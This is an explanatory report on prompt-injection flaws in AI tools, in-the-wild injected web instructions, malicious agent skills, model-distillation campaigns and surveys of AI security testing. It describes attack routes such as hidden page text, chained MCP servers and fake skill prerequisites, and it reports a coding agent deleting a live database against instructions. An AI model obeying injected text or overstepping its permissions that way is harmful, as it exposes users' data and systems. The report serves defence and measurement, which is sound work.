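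Attackers can combine prompt injection with flaws in the software that connects a model to its tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for these connections, and an MCP server is a program that carries out the model's requests. Anthropic maintains an MCP server for Git, which tracks changes to code. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that the security company Cyata found in this server.

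The Git server did not properly enforce a setting that let users restrict it to one project folder, and it passed the model's text to Git commands without adequate checks. A web page or project description with hidden instructions could therefore make the assistant read or delete files elsewhere on the computer. If the user had also connected Anthropic's server for editing files, the attacker could run programs of their choice. The Git server had apparently relied on the model to send only reasonable requests, although outsiders can influence what a model sends.

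A tester could have found the first flaw without a model, by requesting a file outside the permitted folder. Finding the way to run programs required testing both servers together, because neither server alone allowed it. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Patches Git MCP Server Flaws Enabling Prompt-Injection RCE*, Anthropic removed one of the Git server's tools and tightened its checks on the others.

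### What 295 advisories say about the causes

Shared software libraries supply a larger sample than these individual cases. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mentioned language models or related software. Advisories classify flaws by CWE, a standard list of weakness types. The six commonest types were all familiar from older software:

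| Weakness | What goes wrong | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | The program runs code that an attacker supplied | 24 |
| Command injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a command | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | Loading stored data can run an attacker's code | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | An attacker's text becomes a command to the computer itself | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser | 19 |
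| Path traversal | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | 18 |

Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected the data. They also read 100 of the advisories closely and sorted them by how the AI system was exposed. An advisory could fall into more than one category. Supply-chain problems appeared in 44, excessive permissions in 20 and prompt injection in 18. Ten involved both prompt injection and excessive permissions, so 72 of the 100 involved neither.

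This is good evidence that many security flaws in AI software are ordinary software flaws. A developer who checked file paths and never passed raw text to a command would avoid many of them without knowing anything about language models. SearchLeak partly supports this. Taler argues that the attack needed all three of its weaknesses, two of which were long-known web bugs, so fixing either of those would have stopped it.

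However, the study could hardly have found many flaws of the other kind, because GitHub's advisories cover packages that developers download and leave out hosted assistants such as Copilot. A model's tendency to obey a malicious email isn't a defect in any package, so nobody would normally file an advisory about it. The sample also includes 35 advisories that Shifat and colleagues' keyword search picked up for packages that have little to do with language models.

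The labels given to flaws also make new problems look like old ones. MITRE's *CWE-1427* classifies prompt injection as a subtype of command injection, though according to its notes, indirect prompt injection may need a different label. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from the Spanish cyber security institute INCIBE, listed EchoLeak as command injection, and the current CVE record lists it under a still broader type of injection. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* page shows only 17 flaws with the prompt-injection label. One is that an installer for building-control software can load the wrong file, which doesn't sound like prompt injection.

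Kiro Web, a coding service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, had a flaw that AWS labelled as both command injection and prompt injection. According to the record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre, an attacker could run commands in a customer's workspace if the agent repeated certain crafted content back to the user. The flaw arose only with particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, so a reviewer who read the code but tested with a different model could have concluded that the service was safe.

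The key leaks from coding agents are even less like an ordinary bug. The agents had legitimate access to the keys and were supposed to read the comments. Better input checks would not reliably prevent such leaks, because a malicious comment can be ordinary English. For the email assistant, ordinary code review would therefore be an easy first step that removes many of the ways an injection could cause damage, but it would not test whether the model follows instructions from a stranger.

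### How reports reach makers

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the maker time to fix it before publishing. Aim did this with EchoLeak, whereas Skylight had published its attack on Cylance without warning the company. The process can be slow even for ordinary code. Cyata reported the Git server's flaws in June 2025, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, Anthropic accepted the reports in September. The last fix came in December, and the flaws became public in January 2026.

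Many makers also pay bounties for reports. All three makers of the hijacked coding agents paid Guan's team, but none of them issued a CVE number or a public advisory, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register. The bounties helped inform the makers, but a customer who searched CVE for known flaws in these agents would not have found this one.

Researchers also need some assurance that a maker won't sue them or report them to the police. Bounty rules often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It concerns security flaws, so it fits research into the theft of files through Copilot better than attempts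 to make a chatbot give dangerous advice.

Disclosure works less well for models than for ordinary software, partly because researchers and vendors may disagree about what counts as a flaw. Microsoft treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaking data or taking an action the user didn't intend. This means its staff don't have to investigate every odd answer. But under that rule, a researcher who got a message past Copilot's classifier but found no way to extract data would have nothing to report, even though getting past the classifier is the first half of an attack like EchoLeak.

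Reports about models are also harder to confirm. An attack that worked for the finder may fail when the maker tries it, so MITRE advises running each test several times. A hosted service may have changed in the meantime, and its customers usually can't look up which version they were using. The CVE record for EchoLeak gives only a dash for the affected version. But hosting let Microsoft repair EchoLeak for every customer at once, while users of the Git server had to install the update themselves.

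A flaw in a model may also affect several companies' products. Guan's team found that one method worked on three companies' agents, and many of the attacks in Gray Swan's competitions worked on more than one model. A private report to one company doesn't warn the others, while a public report helps attackers target every product that hasn't been fixed.

### What "fixed" can mean

Microsoft divides defences into deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, and probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. Makers use the word "fixed" for both, so a customer has to ask what changed.

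| What the maker changed | Example | What a customer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Anthropic's checks on file paths | The attack fails every time, if the check has no gaps |
| The system's authority | Anthropic's removal of a Git tool | No instruction can use that tool through the server |
| A route for data to leave | Microsoft's block on certain pictures and links | Data can't leave by that route, but the model may still obey the attacker |
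| The need for approval | Outlook users must send Copilot's drafts themselves | The attacker also has to get past the user |
| The model or a classifier | Microsoft's updates to its injection detector | Fewer attacks work |

The first two kinds of repair are the easiest to verify, because a tester can repeat the attack and expect the same result each time. Closing a route is also worthwhile, but another can easily remain open, as SearchLeak shows. Hackread's *You can't patch your way out of prompt injection* describes another example in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft repaired an injection flaw called ShareLeak, but the finder's research showed that an attacker could still steer an agent towards exposing data through actions it was allowed to take. Hackread concludes that makers can patch a specific exploit but not the whole category of flaw. That is fair for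 an agent that mixes trusted and untrusted text, but a maker can still protect a particular file by denying the agent access to it.

Fixes that only change the model's instructions deserve the least confidence. In an example from MITRE's entry, a chatbot leaks a secret from its hidden prompt. MITRE says that telling the chatbot not to reveal the secret leaves the risk "significantly mitigated", but in the experiment by Deep and colleagues, written security rules held for dozens of rounds and then collapsed. MITRE also suggests keeping the secret out of the prompt, which is much safer.

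MITRE also recommends a new test whenever a developer changes the model or its parameters. The Kiro flaw supports this advice, because the attack worked with some models and not others. If the email assistant's supplier says it has fixed an injection flaw by retraining the model, the company should ask how often an adaptive attacker succeeded before and after the change, and over how many attempts.

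## Attacks recorded against systems in use

A flaw report shows that an attack works on a real product, but not that anyone has used it against a victim. EchoLeak, for example, has no known victims. Evidence of what attackers do comes from searches of the public web, collections of incident reports, and companies' accounts of what they found in their logs.

### Instructions planted on the public web

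For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of a public web archive from October 2025. It covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as those telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers checked the matches, partly by hand, and rejected more than half of those from the archive.

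This left 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two search engines for internet-connected servers supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387. The full set is useful for studying what the instructions look like, but only the archive figures help estimate how common they are, because the researchers asked the search engines only for servers that matched.

Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the instructions, and one template appears on about half of the 2,042 hosts. In the archive, site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites. Contributors, such as people posting job adverts, placed 17.6%, and commenters placed 1.8%.

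Many of these operators seem to be defending their sites against AI crawlers that collect their content. About 4,100 instructions prohibited the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,100 were meant to make AI visitors reveal themselves. The largest group, about 8,500, were requests for nonsense such as random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class these requests as offensive, but an operator may see feeding nonsense to a crawler as self-defence. Only 13 instructions were attempts to steal data, and nine of those were requests for only the model's hidden prompt.

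About 87% of the instructions were invisible to a human visitor. Some were in headers, which a server sends before the page and a browser does not display, and others were in tiny or white-on-white text. Hidden text is therefore a useful sign that someone is addressing a machine, but it does not reliably indicate malice.

To measure the effect, the researchers took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats.

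| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's whole response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following 8% of the injected instructions in plain text. Plain text removes clues that a passage is hidden or isn't part of the article, while the other formats preserve them. Some of the low rates are less reassuring because the longer formats exceeded some models' capacity and produced no usable answer. These errors can't explain all the low rates, because snapshots rarely caused errors and had the same 1.1% rate as HTML. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

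These percentages are for mostly crude, fixed text and models that could only write a summary, so they are weak evidence of what a tailored message would do to an agent with tools. The search also missed images, most wordings in other languages, and sites that show the instruction only to AI agents. The main limitation for the email assistant is that nobody can search private inboxes this way.

### What Google and the security vendors saw

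Google ran a similar search on several monthly versions of the same archive and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft were cruder than attacks researchers had published in 2025.

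*Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes 12 cases that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in its own monitoring. One was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. Other pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account or delete a database. Unit 42 concluded that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, but it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in use. It rated severity by what the page's author wanted, so an order to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent with database access ever reads it.

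Data destruction made up 14.2% of the attacks that Unit 42 detected. The nearest category in the study by Khodayari and colleagues, destructive commands, made up about 1%. The percentages differ partly because the categories don't match exactly, but probably more because a security company's monitoring and a general web archive contain different pages. Neither percentage describes the web as a whole.

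Other vendors have reported attempted payment fraud. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes pages found by Forcepoint with complete payment instructions for agents. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler had found hidden text steering agents into cryptocurrency payments. These companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Unit 42's report promotes its products by name. The pages are real, but they show only that someone attempted theft, and a vendor has little reason to stress that limit.

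Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and saw this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse but no evidence of coordination. People copy jokes and anti-crawler notices too, so reuse by itself is weak evidence of a criminal campaign, and neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated one.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Web searches find attempted attacks but not what resulted from them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. It counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence, so a demonstration on a live product normally doesn't qualify.

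| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

The 84% in the top row is the share of recorded attacks on agents that caused harm. It can be much higher than the share of all attempts that succeed, because attacks often become known through the harm they cause. Suppose attackers made 10,000 attempts and 100 of them caused harm. If 92 of the harmful attempts and 18 of the 9,900 failures became public, the registry would show harm in 92 of 110 records, or 84%, although the true rate was 1%.

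The 1% figure for responsible disclosures does not measure safety either, because researchers who report a flaw normally stop before hurting anyone. These records would show almost no harm even if every flaw were easy to exploit.

The overall share of 38% depends on the mix of records. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved realised harm. One independent research website supplied 75 of these records, none involving realised harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%. The share in the registry can therefore change with how much one source publishes, even if the agents do not change.

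Kumar and colleagues say their counts can't be used to estimate failure rates or compare vendors. A record may represent one victim or a whole malware campaign. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second reviewer could see those labels while checking them. The researchers' employer sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

The registry is better evidence of which kinds of harm occur. Its records of harm include almost as many cases with no attacker as cases of attacks in the wild. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to make changes. A programme of adversarial tests could miss this kind of failure because nobody had to trick the agent.

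### Malicious skills and a stolen release token

Some attackers have targeted the components people add to agents, such as skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. In February 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reported 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380 from public registries, or about one in 630. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco finding that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in one registry, ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. The average across registries would have badly understated the risk of installing a skill from ClawHub.

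*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Of these, 86.3% offered a harmless-looking task but told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Most of the skills came from a few large campaigns, and their aims, such as stealing passwords, were familiar from older malicious software packages. These figures count packages, not victims, but they show attackers working at a scale that the web searches did not find. A rule against installing unapproved software would stop most of these skills.

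Documented cases of harm from a hijacked agent are much harder to find. In a 2026 record from the Agent Incident Registry, a flaw involving an agent exposed a release token, a credential for publishing new versions of software. Someone then used the token to publish an unauthorised version. This is one of the two responsible disclosures with realised harm. If the keys that Guan's team extracted from coding agents had the right permissions, an attacker could misuse them in the same way. Such an attack can reach everyone who installs the software, including people who have never used an AI agent.

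### Mass querying to copy models

The largest recorded attacks are attempts to copy models by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which helps explain why limiting each account's use is a weak defence.

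Later campaigns were larger. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, reported that by September Anthropic had counted almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, about 1.6 million a day between May and July 2026, to Alibaba.

Some of the campaigns sought the models' reasoning, which developers usually hide or summarise because it is valuable for training a rival model. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, operators manipulated its models into reproducing this reasoning without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. A conventional security audit of those databases could therefore have found nothing wrong while the copying went on.

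The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Published in September, it named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI, and the agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies and the American developers all have an interest in the contest with Chinese companies, and much of the evidence is in logs that outsiders can't inspect. Fortune (2026) also asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, since developers routinely distil their own models. Using thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic alleges, is harder to call standard practice. How much the copying improved the rivals' models is much less certain than the number of queries.

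### Instructions from a cloud provider

In December 2026, a developer reported that ordinary queries made through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned error messages with text addressed to the AI agent running them. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained requests for the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and permitted tools. Before the developer's report, a company might reasonably have treated error messages from its own cloud provider as safe for an agent to read.

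Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would stop returning such information as prompts. The developer's tests cast some doubt on this explanation, because a single request returned the text if it carried the tool's exact identifying string, though an earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged his account or computer. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, and there is no evidence that any agent supplied the data.

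This resembles the website operators' attempts to identify AI visitors, except that the sender was a supplier the customer was paying and asked for much more. The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for the provider's own domain, so a defence that trusts any authenticated supplier would have let the instructions through. A tester could check for this weakness by putting a harmless instruction in a tool's error message and seeing whether the agent follows it.

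### Why recorded harm is smaller than tests suggest

In laboratory tests, adaptive attackers beat most published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time, and competition participants broke every model they were given. The public record of prompt injection, by contrast, contains thousands of crude attempts but few cases with a documented victim. Recorded campaigns to copy models, however, used millions of queries, while the laboratory comparison of extraction attacks allowed only 1,000.

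A simple formula helps to separate the possible reasons:

public cases of harm ≈ *A* × *s* × *d*

The number of public cases of harm depends on how many attacks occur, how often they cause harm, and how often that harm becomes public. Suppose 10% of attacks cause harm. A thousand attacks would produce 50 public cases if half of the harm came to light, and 100,000 attacks would produce the same 50 if only 0.5% of it did. The number of public cases is therefore not enough to tell how many attacks occurred. Laboratory tests help estimate only how often attacks cause harm, and only for the attackers and systems tested.

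*A* may be small because attackers lack an incentive. Google argues that they weigh costs against benefits, and that prompt injection used to be difficult and hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. The rest of the record fits this explanation well. Attackers spent heavily where the reward was clear, as with copying a leading model. The people who planted skills on ClawHub mostly used a false prerequisite, an old trick that requires no research into language models, and they had little reason to develop a harder method while this one was still profitable.

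This offers little reassurance to a company about to give its assistant more permissions, because each one gives an attacker more to gain. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks, and Google expects the attacks to increase in number and sophistication.

Defences may also be keeping *s* low. Most models in the web study ignored most of the planted instructions, and the best commercial models resist most single attempts even by skilled attackers. But even a weak defence stops crude attempts, so their failure shows little about how a determined attacker would fare. The incident record can't show whether defences are keeping *s* low either, because the sources for 390 of the registry's 487 records don't establish whether a safeguard held or failed, and companies seldom report attacks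 they blocked. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from.

The remaining possibility is that *d* is small because victims don't notice the harm. This is most plausible for stolen data, since the owner still has the original. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen a broken image at most, and in the competition of late 2025 many hijacked agents gave the user a normal-looking reply. The developer who exposed Alibaba Cloud's instructions had an obvious warning because his queries stopped working, but an injection that lets the user's task finish normally gives no such warning. Victims are more likely to notice fraudulent payments and deleted databases, though they may not realise that an injected instruction caused them.

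Large incident collections fill less of this gap than their size suggests. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 7,714 "incidents", of which 6,639 have a usable classification. About 95% of those come from vulnerability databases, which mostly record flaws rather than attacks. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) likewise lists EchoLeak among its incidents, while noting that Microsoft reported no exploitation. Counting such entries as attacks would overstate how often attacks happen, and would still miss thefts that nobody noticed.

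Researchers have searched the public web directly and found mostly crude text, so weak incentives seem the best-supported explanation there. Unseen theft is much harder to rule out for private email, where no comparable search exists. A company can improve its chance of noticing an attack on its own assistant by recording every file the assistant opens and every message it sends, and by adding to its shared folders a decoy contract that no genuine task requires. If text from the decoy appeared in an outgoing message, the company would know that something had gone wrong, and could use the record to help trace which email the assistant had read beforehand.

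## Surveys and audits of how much testing is done

Researchers have tried to find out how many organisations test their AI systems, either by asking them or by reading what they publish. When a headline calls AI systems "untested", it can mean that the owner ran no tests, ran tests but kept the results private, or tested something other than what an attacker would use.

### Early interviews and a survey

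In an early Microsoft study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. The introduction states that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In the detailed findings, however, three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer and 22 of the other 25 organisations said they lacked the tools, so the 25 in the introduction seems to be the number that answered.

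Most of the 28 in the sample were unprepared, and only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The sample was small, however, and weighted towards fields such as finance and health care. Many security analysts assumed that the makers of popular machine-learning software had already tested it against such attacks.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, recruited without payment through personal contacts and online communities. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had experienced a circumvention of an AI system. When asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of those doubted that it was deliberate. The rest described incidents such as data breaches and stolen computing power, or gave too little detail to classify.

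### From 16% to 96%, depending on the question

More recent surveys include direct questions about checks and tests. For its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum surveyed 804 executives, officials, academics and others from 92 countries in August and September 2025. It asked whether their organisation had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, and 64% said yes, up from 37% in the 2025 report. In the 2026 report, 40% of organisations reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once. The Forum names no sponsor in its account of the method.

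The rise is large enough to suggest a real change, but "a process to assess" could mean anything from a form the supplier fills in to weeks of adaptive attacks. The 64% is therefore best read as the share of organisations that do any assessment, however limited.

Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) shows how much estimates of AI testing depend on the wording of the question. Pentera, which sells security testing, commissioned a survey of 300 security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. When asked where they direct penetration testers (people hired to try to break in), 52% included their AI systems. When asked which AI-related scenarios their attack exercises covered, only 4% said none. However, one of the listed scenarios was phishing mail written by AI, which a company could select if it had sent fake mail to its own staff but had not tested any AI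 system.

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), written for the SANS Institute, a security training company, reported on 536 security and IT practitioners. Asked about their work on governing AI, 30% named security assessments and penetration tests, the most common answer. The four reported answers add up to 91%, so respondents may have been limited to one each, in which case more than 30% may do some testing. The survey also found that 61% use AI in red teaming, but this figure counts people who use AI as a tool for attacking any kind of system and does not show how many attack AI systems.

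Two other surveys asked narrower questions. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports a survey by SandboxAQ, a security vendor, of just over 100 security leaders, 28% of whom had carried out a full AI-specific security assessment. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), by IANS, a firm that advises security chiefs, found in August 2026 that 16% of organisations used AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing. About 71% had not yet done any adversarial testing, so some of the remaining organisations may have tried it without making it a regular practice.

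| What respondents said their organisation does | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Covers at least one AI-related scenario in attack exercises | 96% | Pentera |
| Has a process to assess AI tools before deployment | 64% | World Economic Forum |
| Directs penetration testers at AI systems | 52% | Pentera |
| Does AI security assessments and penetration tests as governance work | 30% | Bromiley |
| Has done a full AI-specific security assessment | 28% | BetaNews |
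| Uses AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing | 16% | IANS |

The samples also differ, so question wording can't explain the whole range, but the low figures mostly come from questions about testing AI in particular. Among peers of the company with the email assistant, the share that do the kind of adaptive test it needs is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top. None of these surveys covered whether the attackers adapted to the defences or how many attempts they made.

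### Who answers, and who pays

Respondents don't always know what their organisation does. SANS asked practitioners and a separate group of 57 senior leaders an identically worded question. Half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. With so few leaders, the gap could just about be due to chance, but it is a reason for caution about surveys that question only executives, as Pentera's did.

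THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports that only 6% of education organisations had red-teamed their AI. The figure comes from a survey of 225 people in ten industries by Kiteworks, a security vendor. If the industries were about equally represented, 6% of the education group is one or two people. The headline also gives the figure as 6% of "student-facing systems", which the survey did not count.

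Most of the money for these surveys comes from companies that gain if customers worry about AI security. The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors for its survey, including Google, Microsoft and several security vendors, and itself sells a course on penetration testing of AI systems. Such funding affects which questions get asked and which answers reach the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. Respondents, by contrast, have a reason to overstate their testing, since few security chiefs like to admit that they do none.

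In Bromiley's SANS survey, 69% of respondents said they carried out AI-specific assessments of outside suppliers, yet 47% said they trusted suppliers to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier. At least 16% therefore gave both answers. A company might examine its riskiest suppliers and trust the rest, so Bromiley goes a little too far in concluding that such assessments can only be form-filling. Still, the trust respondents reported resembles what Microsoft's interviewers heard in 2020.

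### What agent developers disclose

Audits of published documents don't rely on people's memory or candour, as questionnaires do. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers gave plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), examined 30 widely used agents in more depth, using public information up to the end of 2025. The researchers, mostly at universities, did not test the agents themselves.

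The survey found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about external testing for 23. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. The share of empty entries was highest for business platforms (66%) and lowest for chat assistants (44%). This is a problem for a company choosing an email assistant, because its shortlist is likely to include business platforms.

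An empty entry shows only that the researchers found nothing. They used "None" where they had confirmed that something did not exist and "None found" where they had failed to find it. They gave each developer four weeks to correct its entry, which could have settled many doubtful cases, but only 23% responded at all and only four made substantive comments. It would therefore misrepresent the findings to say that 25 of the 30 agents have had no safety testing.

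### Marks for evidence that safeguards suffice

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

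Several criteria concern proof that a safeguard is good enough for the risk it is meant to control. On this scale, a score of 25% means a framework partly addresses a criterion, with limited information.

| Type of safeguard | Highest mark for proof that it suffices | Other marks |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of the model | 50% (Amazon) | 25% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 10% or less for the other eight |
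| Protection against misuse | 25% (six companies) | Lower for the other six |
| Measures against loss of control | 50% (OpenAI) | 10% or less for the other eleven |

Amazon received its score for using formal methods (mathematical checks) on some of its security measures. OpenAI scored 50% for describing what its measures should achieve, which is weaker than evidence that they achieve it. Even fewer companies provided for outsiders to verify their safeguards against misuse. Only OpenAI and G42 scored 25% for this, and both made the check optional.

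The marks are low partly because few of the frameworks define a sufficient safeguard in measurable terms, and without that definition nobody can prove that a safeguard is sufficient. Google DeepMind scored 50% for measurable targets on security against theft, but no company scored above 10% for measurable targets on protection against misuse. One such target would be a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without a target, a developer can run thousands of attacks and still have no agreed result that would stop a release.

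The marks don't measure how much testing a company does. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, excluding documents such as the system cards in which Anthropic publishes detailed attack success rates. They also scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the company kept it. As they point out, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share evaluation results.

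Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. That framework came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this connection and publish their reasons for every mark, so readers can check them. The top of the ranking is out of date because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

### Three findings that look alike

According to Staufer and colleagues, a security firm carried out a penetration test of Breeze, HubSpot's agent platform, but HubSpot gives no methods or results. A survey would still have counted this as a test.

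Developers of AI agents often publish tests of the underlying model but not of the agent built on it. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 agents. For Perplexity's browser agent Comet, they found company research on resisting prompt injection but no safety results for Comet itself. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed scope or criteria for red teaming and that most testing is in English only. An organisation can therefore say in good faith on a survey that it has tested its system, even if the test would have missed the attack it should worry about.

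| Source | Can it detect that nobody tested? | Can it detect unpublished tests? | Can it detect tests of the wrong thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Indirectly, from missing tools and knowledge | No | No |
| World Economic Forum, IANS, BetaNews | Yes, if respondents know and admit it | No, they did not ask about publication | No |
| Pentera | Yes, on the same condition | No | Partly, because it separates scenarios |
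| Bromiley | Partly | No | Partly, by comparing supplier checks with trust |
| Staufer and colleagues | No, except where a developer confirms it | Only if the developer mentions the test | Yes, if a document names what was tested |
| Stelling and colleagues | No | No | Only as missing targets and commitments |

For a single product, a buyer can try to settle the matter by asking the supplier for its test report.

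### Does less testing lead to more successful attacks?

None of these studies shows that organisations which test less suffer more successful attacks. Grosse and colleagues came closest to examining this question by checking whether an organisation's size, industry or experience with AI predicted whether it had encountered a circumvention. None of these factors did. Organisations that had encountered one tended to have more protective measures in place, such as incident response plans, probably because an attack prompts people to add defences.

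Pentera asked the same 300 executives about both testing and break-ins. Of these, 225 said that attackers had compromised their company within two years, and 18% of those 225 said the break-in affected AI systems. But Pentera compared testing frequency only with executives' confidence. Of executives whose companies ran penetration tests every quarter, 80% were at least somewhat confident in their AI security, compared with 71% of those whose companies tested once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), a survey report that Google commissioned, likewise links mature governance to higher confidence. Executives may be confident because they haven't noticed attacks, so confidence is a poor substitute for a record of attacks.

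Even a survey that counted attacks could be misleading, because organisations that test probably notice more of them. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 companies without testing suffer a successful attack, and that testing halves this to 50. If companies that test notice 80% of their attacks and the others notice 30%, those that test will report 40 attacks per 1,000 companies and the others 30, so testing will appear to increase attacks.

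Self-reports of attacks are also unreliable. In the SANS survey, 42% of respondents selected "adversarial attacks on AI models" when asked which of the listed techniques they had observed or experienced. Grosse and colleagues' 24 reports fell to five once people had to describe what happened, so the 42% may include many events of other kinds.

The closest thing to a measured benefit comes from ordinary software. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that after Microsoft adopted a secure development process in the early 2000s, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of its database software. These are Microsoft's figures about its own products, they are counts of flaws rather than attacks, and the process included much more than testing. They make it plausible that systematic security work helps, but a company can't use them to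 estimate how much an adaptive test of its assistant would reduce its losses.

Insurers may be best placed to find out whether testing reduces losses. In Pentera's survey, 44% of executives said their insurer required proof of penetration testing for AI systems, and 52% said theirs did not. An insurer that introduced the requirement for some customers before others could compare the two groups' later claims, though the comparison would miss any theft that customers never discovered.

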